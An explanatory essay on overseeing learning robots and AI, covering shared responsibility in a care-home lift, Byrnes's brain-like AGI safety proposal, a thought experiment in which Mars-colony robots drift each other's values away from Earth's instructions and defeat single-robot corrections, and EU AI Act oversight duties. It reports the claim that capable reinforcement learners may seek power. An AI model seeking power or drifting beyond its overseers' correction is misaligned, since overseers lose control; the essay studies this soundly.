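Suppose the nurse and the robot each hold one strap of a sling, both let go and the resident falls. Under a common test of responsibility, each is to blame if the fall would not have happened had they alone acted differently. Both are therefore to blame if one strap can hold the resident, but neither is if it takes two, because neither could have prevented the fall alone.

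A log of the lift might show that the robot loosened its grip a fifth of a second before the nurse did. But the robot may have learned over several weeks to loosen its grip when this nurse shifts her weight. The cause would then lie partly in the nurse's habits and partly in the designer's decision to let the robot learn from them. An investigator would need a record of what the robot learned and when, as well as a record of the accident.

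The problem with the straps is a logical one. Srinivasan and colleagues' work on diffusion of responsibility provides evidence, from ordinary language-model agents, that teamwork can also weaken responsibility beforehand. Their most useful remedy was to name one agent to look after the whole task. A care home could easily adopt this by putting someone in charge of each lift before it starts.

### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

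Steven Byrnes has tried to work out how a very capable machine with a brain-like design might be made safe. In the talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he says he thinks researchers will very likely end up with "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence), for better or worse. He argues that safety researchers should prepare for every plausible route to AGI, including this one, but he doesn't argue for the forecast itself in the talk.

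Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of it, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, learns from scratch during life, like a neural network that starts with random weights. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the goals and rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to Byrnes, explains that the first part can learn almost anything and the second determines what it has to learn.

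On this view, a child who takes a friend's toy might learn to be considerate as follows:

1. The friend cries, and an innate circuit in the steering part responds with an unpleasant signal.
2. The learning part connects the signal with taking the toy.
3. After enough such episodes, the mere thought of taking a toy is unpleasant, and the child leaves it alone.

Byrnes suspects that the innate circuits are fairly simple functions from inputs to outputs. If researchers could identify those functions exactly, engineers might write equivalents into the steering part of a machine. The weight that Yoshida and Man put on a partner's needs is a very crude guess at one such function. Byrnes has the impression that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how animals learn from rewards, but hardly any on what the human reward function contains.

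One difficulty is that the steering part has to respond to things that can't have been built into it at birth. An innate circuit could react to the sound of crying, but it can't contain the idea that a friend has lost her job, which the learning part learns only years later. The steering part must still somehow respond to this as bad news about a friend. Byrnes has published sketches of how this might work, and considers them progress.

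The steering part would be easier for an overseer to read because it would be small and its designers would have written it. The rest would be as hard to read as any large network, and corrections to the steering part would take time to affect it. For example, the learning part might move its estimate of an action's value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward each time the robot takes that action. If the designer cut the reward for a bad habit from 1 to 0, the robot would have to repeat the habit 22 times before the estimate fell from 1 to below 0.1.

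The first open problem on Byrnes's list is to check whether the neuroscience is right, and Byrnes would throw out the rest of the argument if it isn't. Byrnes also says in the talk that its advice may be of little use if AGI isn't a model-based reinforcement learner, which learns from reward and plans with a model of the world. Byrnes has no good answer for cases in which a learned value becomes ambiguous. For example, a machine that values being helpful might meet someone who takes comfort in a false belief, and valuing helpfulness doesn't determine whether it should correct them.

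According to an automatically generated summary posted with *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes's revised series gives more reasons why interpretability can't solve the problem alone, including the size of the systems, their continual learning and competition between developers. Byrnes thinks sufficiently capable reinforcement learners that care about consequences are likely to seek power, though not every AGI must. It would be unsafe to wait for such a machine to behave badly before fixing it.

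Critics object that the brain is less modular than this picture suggests, and that the relevant circuits may differ greatly between people. If so, there may be no single set of functions to copy. They also note that people are often dangerous to each other. Byrnes suspects that the steering part of the brain gives rise to jealousy and pleasure in others' misfortune as well as compassion. Engineers would therefore have to choose what to copy, as Mineault and colleagues also recommend in their roadmap.

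A defender can still make the weaker claim that some people have the motives we would want in a powerful machine. This is plausible, but those people have always lived among others about as strong as themselves, under laws they couldn't rewrite. Experiments on animals and people can test parts of Byrnes's neuroscience, but whether a machine with copied instincts would keep treating people well once it was far more capable than they are is a matter of argument.

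### Robots that change each other's values

Byrnes's proposal works best if the steering part stays as its designers left it. That part might change in Freire and Verschure's unsupervised Mars colony if the robots there could alter one another's values. They might have a sensible reason to do so, since a robot newly arrived from Earth will need to adjust to local conditions.

Suppose ten robots each give a weight of 0.5 to instructions from Earth. A fault then sets one robot's weight to 0 and locks it there. Every day, each of the other nine moves its weight to the average of all ten. Their weights fall to 0.45 after one day, 0.24 after a week and below 0.05 after 22 days. Each weight falls by only a tenth of its value per day, and the nine always match, so an overseer has to compare them with their values at launch to see what has happened.

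Correcting one robot hardly helps. If the overseer resets a single robot to 0.5 when the other eight are at 0.05, the colony's average pulls it down to 0.09 by the next day. If the overseer locks that robot at 0.5 instead, it and the faulty robot pull the other eight in opposite directions, and they settle at 0.25. They recover fully only if the faulty robot is removed or repaired and they have a sound example to follow. An order to stop takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive from Earth.

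Dusk could go wrong without a fault. A robot that values persuading others will alter more robots than one that values mending the air supply, so a value can spread because it leads robots to persuade others, whether or not it helps the colony. It would also be hard to say who was responsible for the result, because the designers gave every robot acceptable values and each robot made only small changes in line with its neighbours.

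This is a thought experiment, and its numbers come from a very simple rule. Yoshida and Man's agents could change a partner's energy but not the formula for its reward. Designers can keep this limit by preventing robots from changing each other's reward formulas, although robots that learn from each other's example might still drift, but more slowly.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes most of the overseer's tasks legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including emotion recognition, and Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws. The oversight duties, given in their current form on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, closely match the first four tasks. For responsibility, *EU AI Act human oversight* points to Article 26, which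 concerns the organisation that uses the system.

| Task | What the Act requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Predict | Overseers can understand what the system can and can't do |
| Check | They can monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias |
| Correct | They can disregard, override or reverse its output |
| Stop | They can halt it in a safe state |
| Assign responsibility | The organisation using it appoints overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need |

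Providers must also supply instructions that explain how to interpret the system's output and, where relevant, its logs, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The reason, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, is that some AI systems are opaque and complex. Article 14 requires overseers to interpret a system's output correctly, taking into account the tools available, but it doesn't demand a full account of the system's internal workings. It is hard to establish whether overseers can interpret output correctly, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is devoted to that problem.

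The Act takes much the same approach to learning after release as the designer who lets only a few quantities change. A high-risk system that undergoes a major change normally counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes that a system learns in use don't count as major if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A care robot that learns each nurse's pace within set limits could qualify, while one that invents new ways of lifting probably could not. Providers must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* sets out. Exactly which changes require a new assessment is still uncertain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was preparing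 guidelines on such changes.

None of these duties depends on whether a system resembles a brain. The European Commission (2025) confirms that the Act's definition of AI covers both systems that learn from data and systems that reason from encoded rules. The same requirements therefore apply to a spiking network and a transformer doing the same job, though they may be harder to meet with one than the other. But architecture does affect who may assess a system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives assessors separate codes for systems that learn from their environment and for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

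The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The timetable is now:

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent duties for machinery, under machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

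The last row matters for many robots because the amendment took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the separate law on machines. The care robot could come under that law, or under the Act itself if it counts as a medical device. If it also reads residents' emotions from their faces, the earlier date for Annex III could apply to that function.

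The duty to inform people is already in force. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that it applies to systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious they are dealing with AI. An organisation that uses emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it, but someone who uses a robot privately at home has no such duty. According to DLA Piper (2026), AI agents that deal with people while booking or negotiating must disclose whom they act for, which should make it easier to trace responsibility.

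The duty to inform people that a system is artificial does not cover machines that communicate only with each other. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* gives the example of assembly robots in a closed factory, but adds that the duty applies if their exchange is one link in a chain that ends with a person. The robots of Dusk could therefore alter each other's values without triggering the duty. Any protection against that would have to come from the high-risk rules, if those rules apply to them.

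Those rules will also leave out many existing machines. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling the same model. A robot that keeps learning can therefore change its behaviour a great deal and remain exempt, because its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
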